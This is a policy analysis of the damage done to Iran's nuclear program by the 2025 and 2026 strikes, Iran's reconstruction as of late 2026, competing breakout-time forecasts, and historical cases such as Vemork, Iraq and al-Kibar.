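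Iran may also have removed some centrifuges from Fordow before the raid. Satellite images showed a line of trucks outside a tunnel entrance, and many people assumed that Iran was moving uranium or equipment out. Albright and Faragasso think dismantling centrifuges would have been slow and might have damaged them. They suggest that Iran may instead have been bringing valuable items in because it thought Fordow was invulnerable.

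Three months after the war, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges. It found "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the bombed plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Iran had installed roughly 22,000 centrifuges in total, so the estimate implies that almost none survived. Iran could still enrich uranium at other sites, which the institute's finding does not cover.

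### Conversion, workshops and scientists

The main conversion plant at Isfahan turned uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges use. Losing it would hamper a large civilian program but would hardly delay a first bomb, because Iran already had about nine tonnes of enriched uranium in gas form.

Isfahan also had a line that could turn enriched uranium gas into metal, which a bomb requires. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, treated its destruction as decisive, telling CBS that Iran "can't do a nuclear weapon without a conversion facility". The Arms Control Association thinks he overstated the effect. Iran had already made small amounts of uranium metal in a laboratory and might still have the equipment to do so. The IAEA estimates that converting the material would take one to three weeks once Iran had a working facility. Albright and Faragasso consider the loss more serious, calling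 it a bottleneck because Iran would have to build a replacement in secret. The loss probably delays a bomb, but nobody has published good evidence of how long the delay would be.

Iran had recovered from a smaller attack in June 2021, when sabotage damaged its centrifuge workshop at Karaj. It repaired the plant and moved equipment to Isfahan. In 2025 Israel hit Karaj, the Isfahan workshop and a building in Tehran where Iran made advanced rotors, so Iran could not simply shift production from one known site to another. Albright and Faragasso could not find the Isfahan workshop in satellite images and think it might have been in the tunnels.

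How soon Iran could enrich again depends more on how many finished centrifuges it had in storage than on the workshops. Since 2021, inspectors had seen new centrifuges only when Iran installed them. According to the Arms Control Association, Iran was known to make centrifuges faster than it installed them, so it may have built up a reserve.

Iran's plans hint at the size of its centrifuge reserve. On 12 June, the day before the war, Iran told the IAEA that it would replace the IR-1s in six Fordow cascades with IR-6s, a much more capable model. Six cascades hold about 1,000 centrifuges, so Iran probably had that many IR-6s in storage or in production. It would have needed more for the new Isfahan plant it declared the same day. These machines may have been at one of the bombed sites, in which case the reserve could be gone too.

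Israel's killing of scientists mainly affects weaponization. An Israeli ambassador said the dead included experts in chemistry, engineering and physics, and nine of them died in the opening strikes. The most prominent was Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization. Israel also bombed several sites linked to weapons research, including Sanjarian, a test site from the program Iran halted in 2003. Albright and Faragasso judged that Iran would now need significantly longer to build even a bomb too large for a missile.

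Iran probably still has records of its earlier weapons research, as Gaietta notes, and the Arms Control Association argues that bombing cannot reverse what Iran has learned. But records don't fully replace experienced people. Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters quote Albright as saying that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". CSIS makes a similar point about skills that take years of practice to acquire. How much the deaths delay Iran depends on whether those killed had trained successors, which outsiders have little way of knowing.

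### The missing uranium

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, 32.3 kilograms more than in mid-May. Analyses from that summer often give about 400 or 408 kilograms because they use the May figure. Iran also had 184.1 kilograms enriched up to 20 percent and about 6,000 kilograms enriched up to 5 percent, all in gas form.

Iran kept its uranium enriched to 60 percent in containers small enough to move fairly easily. On the first day of the war, its foreign minister wrote to the IAEA that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi took this to mean Iran was moving the uranium. A week later a senior Iranian general said Iran had already moved it, but he had an obvious reason to say so even if it wasn't true.

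Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether Iran had moved the stockpile before the strikes. Vice President JD Vance first suggested that it had. Later that week Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Rubio and President Trump said the stockpile was still at the bombed sites during the strikes. Israeli officials believed that Iran had not moved it and that it was buried under Isfahan and Fordow.

The IAEA believes that about half of the uranium enriched to 60 percent was in the tunnels at Isfahan, according to Slattery and colleagues. The United States did not try to destroy those tunnels because they were too deep even for its 30,000-pound bombs, General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, told Congress. A submarine fired cruise missiles at the entrances instead. The IAEA detected no rise in radiation outside the sites, which Gaietta takes as a sign that the attacks may not have hit the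 uranium directly. By February 2026, the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of the uranium was intact, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

The attacks may still have destroyed some of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent. In August 2023, one fuel plant at Isfahan held 83 percent of that stock, and Israel damaged the building in June 2025. Albright and Faragasso could not tell how much was there when Israel struck. Uranium in the tunnels could also be intact but out of reach until Iran dug it out, and the digging might be visible in satellite images.

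Inspectors could settle most of these questions, but they have not been able to check the stockpile for almost eighteen months. The IAEA aims to detect within a month whether a state has diverted enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes a letter of 30 July 2025 in which the agency told Iran that its check of the stockpile was already overdue.

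The agency's report of 1 September 2026 still relied on the June 2025 estimate, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded access again that November. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) complained in June 2026 that Grossi had said much more about the uranium's location in interviews than his agency had in its reports.

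### Why the stockpile matters most for breakout

Breakout time is the shortest of the three timelines, and it now depends mainly on Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent. Starting with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, an ideal plant would remove about 988 unwanted atoms to reach 60 percent and only about 4 more to reach 90 percent.

A small plant can therefore enrich Iran's existing stockpile to weapon grade, as the country's output before the war suggests. Fordow had only 16 of Iran's roughly 125 cascades, but it produced 166 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent in the last quarter before the strikes, according to the Arms Control Association. The pilot plant at Natanz produced 19 kilograms. The underground plant at Natanz, with 102 cascades, was enriching uranium only to about 5 percent. Iran needed that plant to build up its stockpile but does not need it for the final enrichment.

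CSIS estimates what the uranium is worth in time by comparing two cases, both of which assume that Iran had thousands of spare centrifuges.

- **Iran keeps its stockpile.** It could have enough material for one bomb in roughly one to three months, using less than a tenth as many cascades as before the war.
- **Iran loses its 20 and 60 percent uranium.** It would have to start again from low-enriched uranium, which would take at least 6 to 12 months.

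The second figure looks low, because the steps CSIS lists for that case would take about 9 to 17 months unless Iran did some of them at the same time. Even by the published figures, destroying the plants lengthened breakout from about a week to between one and three months, and destroying the uranium as well would have added roughly another half year or more.

By the IAEA's measure, Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium is enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further, so an attack that destroyed nine tenths of it would still have left enough for one. But Iran could not enrich the uranium further without any working centrifuges.

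### Forecasts of the recovery

Davenport records most of the official statements from the first ten days after the American raid. The table adds independent estimates and a US intelligence estimate that Slattery and colleagues reported in May 2026.

| Date | Who | Forecast | Confidence | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2025 | Defense Intelligence Agency (leaked) | "maybe a few months" | Low | Delay to the program; exact measure unclear |
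| 24 June | Albright and Faragasso | "a long time" | Not stated | Return to the old enrichment capacity |
| 25 June | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "many years" | Not stated | Delay to Iran's ability to build weapons |
| 25 June | Tulsi Gabbard, US intelligence director | "years" | Not stated | Rebuilding Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan |
| 29 June | Rafael Grossi, IAEA | "matter of months" | Not stated | Resuming some enrichment |
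| 2 July | Pentagon | One to two years | Not stated | Delay to the program; exact measure unclear |
| 9 July | Arms Control Association | Weeks, in the worst case | Very uncertain | Breakout time |
| July | CSIS | 1 to 3 months, or at least 6 to 12 without the stockpile | "highly speculative" | Breakout time |
| Summer 2025, reported 4 May 2026 | US intelligence agencies | About nine months to a year | Broad agreement, some outliers | Time to a bomb |

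Several of these forecasts are compatible because they are about different tasks. Gabbard could be right that rebuilding three large sites would take years, and Grossi could be right that Iran could run some centrifuges again within months. Albright and Faragasso wrote that the attacks had "effectively destroyed" the enrichment program, but they also warned that Iran could use its remaining uranium and uninstalled centrifuges to make weapon-grade material. The Arms Control Association's worst case, a breakout time of weeks, depends on that same uranium and those same centrifuges.

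The estimate of nine months to a year is the total time Iran would need to make a bomb, not the length of the setback. Before the war, the same agencies had put that time at three to six months, so the implied setback is about six months at either end of the range. That isn't far from the leaked view, which Trump and other officials rejected, that the strikes had set Iran back "maybe a few months".

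The Pentagon's estimate of one to two years is harder to reconcile with the nine months to a year that other officials later described to Reuters. If the strikes had delayed a bomb by that long, Iran would have needed 15 to 30 months in total to build one. The Pentagon may have been measuring the time to rebuild, which would resolve the conflict. Otherwise, parts of the US government disagreed substantially about the effect of the strikes.

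The US estimate of nine months to a year also suggests that Iran suffered important losses beyond the plants. Before the war Iran could have produced the material for a bomb within about a week, so nearly all of the three to six months was for weaponization. In the quicker CSIS case, breakout would now take one to three months. The total would still be three to six months if Iran worked on the weapon while making the material, or four to nine months if it did one after the other. To reach nine months to a year, the agencies presumably assumed either that Iran would have trouble getting at its uranium or restarting centrifuges, or that the attacks on scientists and laboratories had slowed weaponization.

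According to CSIS, the Israeli commission said the damage could last "many years" if Iran did not get access to nuclear material. Israeli officials believed the uranium was buried, while Grossi thought Iran had moved it. This disagreement could account for much of the gap between Israel's forecast and the others. Only inspections or good intelligence could establish whether any centrifuges survived and how many spare ones Iran had.

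The United States and Israel had also disagreed before the war about how quickly Iran could build a weapon. US analysts thought Iran would need at least three months to assemble one it could deliver, while Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. According to CSIS, they were mostly describing different weapons. Israel's shorter estimate strengthened the case for attacking, and after the war its longer forecast for Iran's recovery made the attack look more successful.

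American officials had similar reasons to favor a long forecast, since Trump had declared the program "obliterated" before anyone could properly assess the damage. CIA director John Ratcliffe joined Gabbard in disputing the leaked assessment, citing "credible intelligence" that the strikes had "severely damaged" the program. The assessment did deserve some skepticism, because the agency that produced it had low confidence in it and used intelligence gathered only up to the day of the American raid. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Hegseth fired the agency's director two months later.

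Later statements did little to narrow the range of forecasts. Kurdistan24's *Iran Nuclear Program ‘Neutered’ in 12-Day War* summarizes a column by David Ignatius of *The Washington Post*, who cited Israeli and American sources as saying the program was out of action "for at least a year, and probably far longer". In February 2026 Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, said Iran was about a week away from having enough material for a bomb. A week was roughly Iran's breakout time before the war. Witkoff's claim could have been true in 2026 only if Iran had a working enrichment plant, or if he was leaving out the time Iran would need to set one up.

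By May 2026, two months of renewed war had not changed the US estimate. Slattery and colleagues explain that American forces had focused on conventional targets, although Israel had hit some important nuclear sites. They add that significantly slowing the program may require destroying or removing the enriched uranium. Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear program, told them that Iran still had all of its nuclear material "as far as we know", and that it was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

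The estimate had also stayed the same for almost a year because it counts from the day Iran decides to build a bomb. In March 2025 US intelligence judged that Iran was not building one. If Iran had no plan to build one, the strikes did not delay such a plan. They increased the time Iran would need after deciding, but they also ended the inspections that would probably have revealed a breakout at its declared plants.

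### Three routes to recovery

Forecasters also assumed different things about what Iran would do next. Nephew's analysis for the Washington Institute describes several routes, and the June 2025 damage affects each differently. He thinks Iran is least likely to give up enrichment and rely on foreign reactors.

**Rebuilding the old program** would take the longest. Iran spent most of twenty years building it, and would have to replace its conversion plants and tens of thousands of centrifuges, probably at sites harder to attack. If Iran let inspectors in, it could still argue that its aims were peaceful. But Israel and the United States had just bombed inspected plants, so Nephew doubts that Iran would rebuild under inspection without a political deal protecting the new plants. Rebuilding everything in secret would cost as much and carry a higher risk of another war.

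**A smaller hidden program** would need only enough centrifuges to finish enriching the existing stockpile. Iran could bury it deeper, build it more cheaply and hide it more easily, though Iran could no longer claim a civilian purpose. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* calls Pickaxe Mountain a candidate site for every stage from making centrifuge parts to enriching uranium. If Iran had spare centrifuges ready, it might need only weeks or months. But the war had shown how well Israel's spies knew the program, and the Arms Control Association points out that Iran might have to work slowly to avoid detection. The shortest breakout estimates assume that Iran would work as fast as it could.

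**A direct attempt at a bomb** would skip further enrichment. Nephew thinks Iran could probably make several crude weapons from the uranium it had, without rebuilding much, although they might be too large for a missile. CSIS agrees that this is technically possible but considers it unlikely, because such a weapon would be cumbersome, inefficient and a poor deterrent. Nephew is less dismissive, reasoning that Iran already relies on proxy forces, missiles and drones to make up for a weak conventional military, so its leaders might also accept an unconventional nuclear weapon, at least for a time.

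Iraq planned something similar with its reactor fuel in 1990, but war stopped the work before it had finished designing the weapon. Iran would face a comparable problem, with fewer experienced scientists and without its main plant for making uranium metal. On this route, the loss of 20,000 centrifuges would cause no delay, and the time to a bomb would depend on how long weaponization took.

The official forecasts are hard to compare partly because they rest on different assumptions about how Iran would rebuild. According to CSIS, US intelligence seemed to expect Iran to repair the bombed sites, while Mossad reportedly expected it to abandon them and start somewhere new. Mossad's assumption alone should have made Israel's forecast the shorter one, because building a small new plant takes less time than restoring Natanz. Israel still forecast a delay of many years, so it was probably assuming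 that Iran would be unable to reach the uranium.

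## What has Iran rebuilt since the strikes?

By early December 2026, almost eighteen months after the June 2025 strikes, Iran had not visibly repaired any of its bombed enrichment plants, and nobody had published evidence that it was enriching uranium again. Elsewhere, it had fortified tunnel entrances, rebuilt a suspected explosives test site, and done more work than ever at Pickaxe Mountain, its unfinished underground complex near Natanz. Iran may be unable to restore its enrichment program, may be waiting until rebuilding is safer, or may already have started again somewhere that outsiders have not found.

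### From the ceasefire to the second war

Outsiders had only eight months to observe Iran's recovery from the first strikes, between the ceasefire of 24 June 2025 and the next attack on 28 February 2026. Five months after the ceasefire, the Institute for Science and International Security reviewed satellite images of the main sites and found that Iran had made "minimal progress" in restoring what it had lost.

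At Natanz, Iran filled in and capped the hole American bombs had made above the underground halls. It did not repair the pilot plant, the power supply or a broken steam pipe. In late August and early September, it moved at least 19 chillers from the cooling system to scattered spots around the site. Chillers are hard to replace, so Iran probably wanted to keep a second attack from destroying them all. The move also suggests that the halls were not running, since a working plant would have needed the chillers.

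At Fordow, crews built roads to the bomb holes and put up a crane beside one of them, apparently to inspect the damage. Then they filled the holes with soil and left the tunnel entrances blocked. Iran did not clear the rubble at its Karaj centrifuge workshop. By contrast, after the 2021 sabotage there, it moved production elsewhere within about seven months.

Iran was busier at the Isfahan tunnels, where the IAEA thinks it stored about half of its 60 percent enriched uranium. It probably regained access to the northern entrance within days of the ceasefire. It later rebuilt that entrance and placed two thick barriers in front to stop a cruise missile from flying straight in. Images show frequent traffic and, on 20 November, what looks like an open door. Iran had buried all three entrances by mid-February 2026, according to *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US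 Tensions* (Delrue, 2026), which summarizes Reuters reporting.

So for at least part of those eight months Iran could probably drive in and out of the tunnels, and the uranium containers are only about the size of scuba tanks. In November 2025 the IAEA still believed the uranium had not left the sites where Iran had kept it. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) found no evidence of an attempt to recover it before the second war. Both judgments may be right, but they depend on satellites and spies to have noticed any removal.

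Iran also cleared debris from at least three sites that the Institute links to weapons research. One was the headquarters of SPND, the military research organization that took over from the weapons program Iran halted in 2003. Iran could be preparing to rebuild or trying to remove evidence before inspectors return.

Taleghan 2, a building in the Parchin military complex, is the clearest case of reconstruction, although Israel wrecked it in October 2024, not in the June strikes. Iran started rebuilding in mid-May 2025 and by November had nearly finished a 40-meter hall around a large cylinder, possibly a chamber for testing high explosives. In January 2026, Iran was encasing the hall in concrete, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026). The Institute had no evidence that the new building had a nuclear purpose. But Iran built a hardened, specialized building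 in about eight months, so a shortage of builders or concrete does not explain why it did not rebuild Natanz and Fordow.

The *New York Times* reviewed satellite images of roughly two dozen bombed sites and found construction at more than half of them, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Much of this work was probably not nuclear, because Iran seems to have given priority to missile production. At Natanz, however, the review found a new roof over a destroyed building, photographed on 30 January 2026. The roof hides any activity underneath but does not restore any enrichment capacity.

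### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran began tunneling at Pickaxe Mountain in late 2020, a few months after sabotage wrecked its centrifuge assembly center at Natanz. Iran said it would assemble advanced centrifuges at the new site, and the Institute expects that it could assemble several thousand a year. Six years later the site still does not seem to be operating. Iran had other workshops for most of that time and may not have been in a hurry, but the delay suggests that a deeply buried replacement takes much longer to build than the plant it replaces.

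The June 2025 strikes did not interrupt the work for long. That fall, Iran extended the security wall, covered two tunnel entrances with rock and dirt, and added to the piles of excavated material, according to *Washington Post* analysts whose findings appear in Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026). *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reports more road activity in 2026 than in any earlier year of the project. Iran also reinforced the entrances, paved the internal roads and removed excavated rock.

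Some of this work took place after 17 June 2026, when Iran signed a memorandum with the United States promising to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program". Whether Iran broke that promise depends on whether maintaining the status quo allowed it to continue projects already under way.

According to CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026), Western intelligence suspects that Iran is building an undeclared enrichment plant at Pickaxe Mountain, and Israeli intelligence has reportedly claimed that Iran moved centrifuges there. Bermudez could neither confirm nor refute the Israeli claim, but doubts that Iran is enriching there yet because so much construction is still going on. That seems reasonable, since vibration easily damages centrifuges, though Iran could still be storing them at the site.

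The common estimate that the halls lie 80 to 100 meters deep is weak, because analysts base it on the amount of excavated rock, and a tunnel produces the same amount whether it slopes up, down or not at all. Iran has also buried the entrances to an older tunnel complex nearby, which dates from 2007. A truck left that area on 18 June 2025, before the American raid, and the Institute suspects that Iran may have moved enriched uranium there from Natanz. A single truck is weak evidence of this, and nobody has been able to check whether it happened.

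### What the 2026 war added

The second war did little new damage to the enrichment plants, most of which were already wrecked. The war's first known strikes on a nuclear site hit two access points to the underground plant at Natanz, according to The Express Tribune's *Satellite imagery shows apparent attack on Iranian nuclear site, report says* (2026). Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that analysts think the attackers may have wanted to seal off the plant and any uranium underground.

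The more important strikes were on weaponization. On 3 March Israel announced that it had bombed Min Zadai, a partly underground complex near Tehran where it said scientists were developing nuclear weapons components. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that the attackers also hit the rebuilt Taleghan 2 and a laboratory beside Malek Ashtar University in Tehran. In late March Israel bombed a uranium-processing facility. WHMI, an American radio station, reports that the head of SPND was also killed in 2026. It quotes Jim Lamson, a research associate who studies the program, as saying that the full effect on weaponization "remains unclear".

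Most of what the public knows about Min Zadai comes from Israel. Grossi said on 2 March that the IAEA saw no "structured program to manufacture nuclear weapons" in Iran. If Israel is right about the site, Iran restarted some weapons work in secret within eight months of the first strikes. That would be the best evidence so far of hidden rebuilding, and evidence that Israel can detect it.

### Two assessments in May 2026

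In May 2026, while US intelligence agencies kept to their estimate of nine months to a year, the Institute for Science and International Security published a much more favorable assessment of the strikes. *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports the Institute's conclusion that Iran's chances of completing a weapon were technically low even over one to two years. According to the article, assessments before June 2025 gave Iran a high chance of success in under six months. The Institute counted at least six destroyed sites with confirmed links to the nuclear program and three more with possible links.

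The two assessments conflict less than they appear to, because how quickly Iran could build a bomb is a separate question from how likely it is to succeed. Suppose a weapon requires four difficult steps and Iran has a 70 percent chance of getting each one right at the first attempt. Iran might finish in nine months if every step works, but the chance of that is only about one in four. Killing experienced scientists could lower those odds a great deal without changing the shortest possible schedule. Albright made a similar point to Reuters, saying the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

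Iran can also work on the weapon while it makes the material. If the material takes nine months, bombing could lengthen the weapon work from three months to eight without delaying the bomb. The agencies have not published their reasoning, so this is only one possible explanation.

The choice of starting date could also explain some of the difference. The American estimate compares May 2026 with the summer of 2025, when Israel had just bombed several weapons research sites. If Iran rebuilt some of that capacity over the winter and lost it again in March, the net change since the summer would be small. The March strikes would still have been worthwhile for the attackers, because they would have undone eight months of recovery.

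The Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story on the American estimate, adds that the true setback may be larger. Rubio argued that destroying Iran's air defenses had also reduced the danger, because Iran could no longer protect its sites if it rushed for a bomb. The loss of those defenses makes an Iranian attempt easier to interrupt but does not lengthen the time Iran would need.

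The Institute says the American view doesn't fit the visible destruction. But images of ruined buildings cannot show whether Iran had already removed the equipment, or how much of it Iran would need for a crude weapon. The Institute is probably right that Iran's chances of success have fallen, but there is weaker evidence that the minimum time Iran would need to build a bomb is much longer. In August James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, still thought Iran could build one in less than a year, and perhaps "substantially less".

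### The position in late 2026

On 27 October Grossi told the UN Security Council that since June 2025 the IAEA had "not identified any activity to repair or reconstruct" the bombed facilities, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). His statement covered the damage from both wars, but not Pickaxe Mountain, which had not been bombed, or any site the IAEA did not know about.

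The Isfahan enrichment plant that Iran declared just before the June 2025 war may be an empty hall, a damaged one, or the only enrichment plant Iran has left. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing started. Diplomats think the plant is in the tunnels, according to Reuters, and Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the June strikes had affected it. But in its report of 13 November 2026, the agency still could not say where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, and wrote that it was increasingly concerned.

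That month, Iran told the agency that it would not discuss inspections while the United States was threatening to attack. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that Iran said it had no guarantee that the United States would not use inspectors' findings to choose targets. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from the bombed sites, and accused Iran of stonewalling. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

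Iran has reason to worry that disclosure could help its attackers choose targets, since Israel and the United States have already bombed plants that were under inspection. But that worry does not explain everything it refuses to disclose. The attackers already know where Natanz and Fordow are, and an inspection there would mostly reveal what had survived. According to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), Grossi said on 18 November that Tehran now tied the inspectors' return to a wider agreement, which suggests that it also sees access as leverage.

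Late in November, analysts drew attention to a new tunnel complex near Behjatabad, halfway between Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that visible work began in December 2025 and that the site now has at least four active tunnel entrances. The Institute for Science and International Security would not rule out a nuclear purpose. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thought it could be a missile base, because it resembles others in Iran. So far, its location is the main reason to connect it with the nuclear program.

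President Trump said that same week that the United States would "definitely" hit Pickaxe Mountain if it attacked Iran again, but that it had not seen "any real activity" there recently. This may be consistent with Bermudez's findings, since his latest images date from August. On 7 December, Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026) reported that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, expected domestic expertise to make reconstruction possible, so even Iranian state media treated rebuilding the damaged sites as something still to come.

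### Is Iran unable to rebuild, waiting, or hiding?

**Iran may be unable to rebuild.** It has lost its known centrifuge workshops and its main conversion plant. The Institute says Iran would have to import many items to replace them, and the UN sanctions that returned in 2025 make those items harder to buy. The conversion plant in particular relied on imported equipment that is now under sanctions. The deaths of scientists probably also made rebuilding harder, although Eslami told Frontline that they had "zero impact".

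Iran has not replaced its centrifuge industry, possibly because it can't. But it has enough workers and machinery to dig tunnels, build missiles and put up Taleghan 2. A lack of capacity therefore doesn't explain why it hasn't cleared the entrances at Fordow or repaired the power supply at Natanz, unless it has concluded that the halls are beyond saving.

**Iran may be waiting to rebuild.** Almost everything it has done at the known enrichment sites, such as scattering the chillers and burying the entrances, protects what is left without restoring production. The threat of attack has been constant. Trump threatened Pickaxe Mountain in July and again in November, and American and Iranian forces were still exchanging fire in September despite an April truce. Visible rebuilding can draw another strike, as it did at Taleghan 2 after Iran spent months rebuilding the site in full view of satellites.

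Iran's last known offer before the second war fits this explanation. In talks on 26 February 2026, it reportedly proposed to stop enriching for several years and then run a smaller program. The Arms Control Association, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, says Iran thought it would need 30 cascades of IR-6 centrifuges. At 160 to 180 machines per cascade, that is about 5,000 centrifuges, so Iran evidently meant to resume enrichment on a fairly large scale. But the offer does not show that it could, because a state with no working plants gives up little by promising to pause enrichment.

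**Iran may be working in secret.** Iraq did this after 1981, and Iran would not need much space. According to Ynet, the Arms Control Association estimates that with about 100 advanced centrifuges and access to its uranium, Iran could make enough weapon-grade material for one bomb within weeks. 100 centrifuges is less than one full cascade, and about a tenth of the IR-6s that Iran had probably built or begun for Fordow before the war.

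Unnamed sources told The Jerusalem Post in September 2026 that Iran was not running any centrifuges and had made no real progress in rebuilding its weapons facilities. But they said a sizable number of centrifuges had survived deep underground. They also warned that Iran could dig toward its buried uranium from a distance, out of sight of satellites, which might take months or years. Israeli intelligence has penetrated the program deeply, so its failure to report a running plant is some evidence that there isn't one, though not conclusive, as the survival of Iraq's main centrifuge site in 1991 showed.

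The best explanation for the state of the known sites is that Iran is waiting for the threat of further strikes to pass. Even then, sanctions and the loss of workshops would limit how fast it could rebuild. Neither explanation rules out a small hidden project. A cautious government might well leave Natanz in ruins because it was working elsewhere, or keep a few centrifuges safe without yet having decided to use them. The table lists evidence that could help distinguish between waiting, limited capacity and a hidden project.

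| Evidence | Iran is unable to rebuild | Iran is waiting | Iran is working in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare centrifuges | Few, or broken | Many, in storage | Some running at an undeclared site |
| 60 percent uranium | All accounted for | All accounted for | Some missing |
| Purchases abroad | Repeated failed attempts | Few attempts | Deliveries with no visible use |
| Known sites after a credible end to the threat | Little change | Repairs soon begin | Little change |

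Inspectors could supply most of the first two kinds of evidence, but the third would have to come from intelligence agencies and customs officers. The fourth would require a settlement that Iran believed in, and there has been none since the first strikes. We can learn little from Iran's refusal to admit inspectors, because Iran might be concealing weakness, protecting what it has saved, or hiding new work.

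### Estimating without inspectors

Every estimate of Iran's breakout time depends on how much enriched uranium it can reach and how many centrifuges it can run. The last verified figures date from June 2025 for the uranium and from early 2021 for the total number of centrifuges. Analysts who assume that no centrifuges survived will conclude that Iran must make new ones before it can break out, while those who assume that 100 advanced ones survived will conclude that it needs only weeks.

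Even at Isfahan, a closely watched site, the amount of enriched uranium is uncertain. *The U.S. War on Iran* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 Grossi put the 60 percent enriched uranium in the tunnels there at a little over 200 kilograms. Ynet reports that the Institute estimates 265 to 287 kilograms. The IAEA's figures imply about 44 kilograms per bomb, so the two estimates differ by more than one bomb's worth.

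American intelligence agencies believe that Iran can still reach the Isfahan uranium through a narrow opening, according to a *New York Times* report cited by the Arms Control Association. An official told the newspaper that the United States and Israel were watching the site and were confident that they would notice any attempt to move the material. Before June 2025, inspectors could count the containers. Surveillance may detect any new attempt to move the uranium, but it can't show whether some was removed before the surveillance began.

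Satellite images can still show with some confidence that Iran has not restored a plant the size of Natanz, which would need large supplies of power and cooling. They are much less useful for ruling out a single cascade in a tunnel, which would probably not change the images. Grossi's October statement is therefore good evidence that Iran's old enrichment industry is still not operating, but weak evidence about the smaller program that Nephew considers most likely.

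## Do other attacks on nuclear programs show the same pattern?

Other attacks mostly fit what happened at Osirak and at Natanz after Stuxnet. Germany and Syria each depended on a single plant and eventually lost it for good, while Iran, which made its own centrifuges, recovered from further sabotage in 2020 and 2021 and enriched uranium to a higher level than before. But these cases come from only a handful of states, most of them at war. They were also a poor guide to what followed the June 2025 strikes. Some scholars had expected Iran to rebuild quickly or to speed up its pursuit of a bomb, but by early December 2026 it had visibly done neither.

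### Vemork, 1942 to 1944

During the Second World War, German scientists planned to use heavy water in their reactors to slow neutrons and so sustain a chain reaction. Their only source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. British commandos tried to attack it in 1942 and failed. Norwegian saboteurs attacked it with Allied support, and in November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it. The bombing set production back by only a few months, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Germany expected more attacks, so in 1944 it tried to ship heavy water and equipment out of Norway by ferry, but saboteurs sank the ferry.

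The plant could recover from one attack, but Germany could not protect it from the next. It is unclear how much the attacks delayed a German bomb, because Germany lost the war without getting a reactor running and might have failed even with all the heavy water it wanted.

### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

The air campaign of early 1991 wrecked most of the Iraqi nuclear sites that the United States knew about, but it did not hit the centrifuge center at Rashdiya. Many of the bombs aimed at known sites missed, and Fuhrmann notes that most were unguided.

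The United States attacked Iraq's nuclear facilities twice more in the 1990s. In January 1993 it fired cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors. Zaafaraniyah was an enrichment-related plant that had survived the war largely intact. In December 1998 American and British forces bombed Iraq, but they seem to have hit only one site relevant to the nuclear program, a plant with machine tools for centrifuge work.

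According to Fuhrmann, the 1993 strike significantly curtailed Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment. That is doubtful, because inspectors had already been dismantling the program for well over a year. Iraq did not rebuild in the 1990s, but inspections and sanctions would probably have kept it from doing so even without the later strikes.

### Al-Kibar, 2007

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. The reactor had not yet started up. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more about them, and never rebuilt. Israel did not admit to the raid until March 2018, according to AFP's *Nuclear targets* (2018).

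BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* quotes American officials as saying in October 2007 that a new reactor would take Syria three to six years to build and could then make enough plutonium for a bomb in about a year. If Syria had started again at once, it would have had the plutonium between about 2011 and 2014. The destroyed reactor was almost finished, so the raid delayed Syria's plutonium by at least about three years. It is less certain that the raid delayed a bomb, because Syria would also have needed a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel, and 19FortyFive's *History Unlearned?* says that nobody found one.

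Syria is the clearest case of a state not recovering from an attack, though the raid may not be the only reason. Syria relied on a foreign supplier whose role was now public. Civil war then broke out in 2011, before Syria could have produced plutonium for a bomb on even the fastest rebuilding schedule.

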